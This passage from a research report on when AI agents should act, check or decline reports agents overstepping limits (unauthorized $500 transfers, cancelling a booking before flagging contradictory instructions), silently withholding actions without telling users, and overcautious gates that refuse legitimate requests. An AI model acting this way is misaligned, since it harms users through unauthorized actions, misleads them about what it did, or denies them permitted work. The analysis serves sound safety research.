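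Qwen3-8B, a small open model, followed the best policy in 94 of 100 games when it had the probabilities and could reason at length. Without the probabilities, it did so in 23 percent of games, though much of the drop comes from the missing information, since an agent can't calculate the best move without it. With the probabilities but without extended reasoning, it followed the best policy in 20 percent of games.

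The gains were much smaller on two more realistic tasks. In one, the model could answer a factual question from memory or accept a penalty to retrieve a document first. Ding and colleagues asked the model how confident it was and corrected its stated confidence using earlier questions, which raised the average reward from 0.283 to 0.293. In the other, the model wrote code to read a data file of unknown format and could run tests first. A small predictor estimated the format from the file's name, which raised the reward from 0.229 to 0.240 without training and from 0.259 to 0.268 with reinforcement learning.

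On the file task, the models without estimates always ran a test before trying any code, even when one test reduced the reward as much as two attempts at the code. Reinforcement learning did not change this. The models with estimates tried the code first more often when a failed attempt reduced the reward only slightly. A model can therefore learn to check without learning when a check is worthwhile.

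An agent that loses only its reward for a wrong answer has no reason to decline, since guessing can't leave it worse off. That is acceptable in a quiz, but not when the agent is deciding whether to delete something. When Wang and colleagues adapted the method to ToolSandbox, it ran almost no checks and approved harmful actions in 63.6 percent of cases, nearly as often as an agent that always proceeded. Their adaptation may not show the method at its best, but the result is consistent with a rule designed for settings where a wrong answer brings neither reward nor penalty.

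### Declining too late

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents decline when they should. It used language models to automatically generate 263 pairs of tasks in simulated environments with working tools. In one task of each pair, the agent should do what the user asks. The other task differs in a single detail, such as a missing tool, a contradictory instruction or a record that conflicts with another, and the agent should refuse or ask for clarification. An agent passes only if it handles both tasks correctly, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero. Three people each reviewed a sample of 100 pairs and rated 94 to 98 percent of them well designed.

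Gemini 3.1 Pro did best of the 17 models, passing 59.5 percent of the pairs, and Claude Opus 4.7 passed 59.4 percent. On average, the models acted correctly in 81 percent of the tasks that called for action and correctly declined 59 percent of the others. Newer Claude and Gemini models declined correctly more often than their predecessors, while newer GPT-5 and DeepSeek models were better at acting but worse at declining. The tests were run in the spring of 2026, and stronger models have appeared since.

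The most dangerous failure was to act first and decline afterwards. Seven models left a passenger without a flight by cancelling the booking before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 noted that a required verification tool was missing but still made unauthorized transfers of $500. Liu and colleagues call this *post-hoc abstention*. It occurred in only 2.6 percent of the runs where the agent should have declined, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 did it about one time in ten on tasks that changed something in the environment. A user who reads only the final message may believe that the agent took no action.

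More checking would not have prevented most failures in the categories where the problem appeared only after the agent had started work, because 74 percent of the agents that failed to decline had already seen the warning in a tool's result. A gate in code can at least ensure that the result is acted on, because the same program reads the result and controls whether the action runs. The gate must still detect when two instructions contradict each other, and AMV-Guard's list of premises about stored facts may not cover that.

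The agents also took little account of consequences. They refused in 63 percent of the should-decline tasks that involved changing something and in 62 percent of those that required only a report. Under the three-way rule, these figures would differ, because a wrong report is usually easier to correct than a wrong payment.

The order of the steps matters as much as the decision to decline. An agent that looks for a new seat before cancelling the old one can discover the contradiction without having changed anything.

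### Who sets the cost of an error

The three-way rule bases decisions on losses that someone has to specify. On ToolSandbox, Wang and colleagues sorted errors into task failure, wrong recipient, policy violation and other failures, and calculated the weights of the first three from training examples. Where an environment gives no signal for setting the weights and no written policy exists, a person has to choose them. The researchers warn that a badly chosen loss can shift the boundary between acting and declining without anyone noticing, and recommend documenting and auditing it. Their simulators also leave out reputational damage, delayed effects and the work that falls on people later.

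The person who wants an action may not be the one harmed by a mistake. The user with the full disk gains from the deletion, but an auditor who needs the exports in January would bear the loss. If the user decides how much weight to give an error, the auditor's loss may count for little. The company's administrator is better placed to set that weight, and could do so once for each type of action.

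The cost of declining needs the same attention, because it moves both thresholds. With the same assumption and the same search as before:

| Situation | Cost of declining | Proceed if an error costs less than | Decline if it costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent can move the files to another disk instead | 0.1 | 0.76 | 3.2 |
| The disk has a few days of space left | 1 | 2.6 | 77 |
| The disk will fill tonight and stop the company's database | 10 | 21 | 815 |

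If the cost of declining is 0.1, the agent should decline both deletions and move the files. If the cost is 10, it should delete the directory without a search when there is a backup, and run the search when there isn't. AMV-Guard evaluates one proposed action at a time, so it does not compare the deletion with the move unless the cost of declining accounts for the move.

If a gate treats errors as very harmful and declining as nearly harmless, it will refuse nearly everything, which harms the people whose legitimate requests it refuses. On AppWorld, AMV-Guard prevented 21 harmful actions and lost 15 completed tasks compared with always proceeding. Even without counting the resources the checks use, that tradeoff is worthwhile only if the average harmful action does more than about 0.7 times as much harm as a completed task does good. This is easy to accept for a lost database but doubtful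 for a wrongly changed phone setting.

The way an agent declines also affects how much trouble declining causes. Liu and colleagues found that in 18 percent of the runs where the agent should have declined, it withheld the action but never told the user. The disk would then stay full without the user knowing why. They count asking for clarification as a correct way to decline, and asking can also serve as a check. If the agent reports that it has not deleted `exports_old` because an auditor might need the files, the user may be able to reply within a minute that the auditors keep their own copy.
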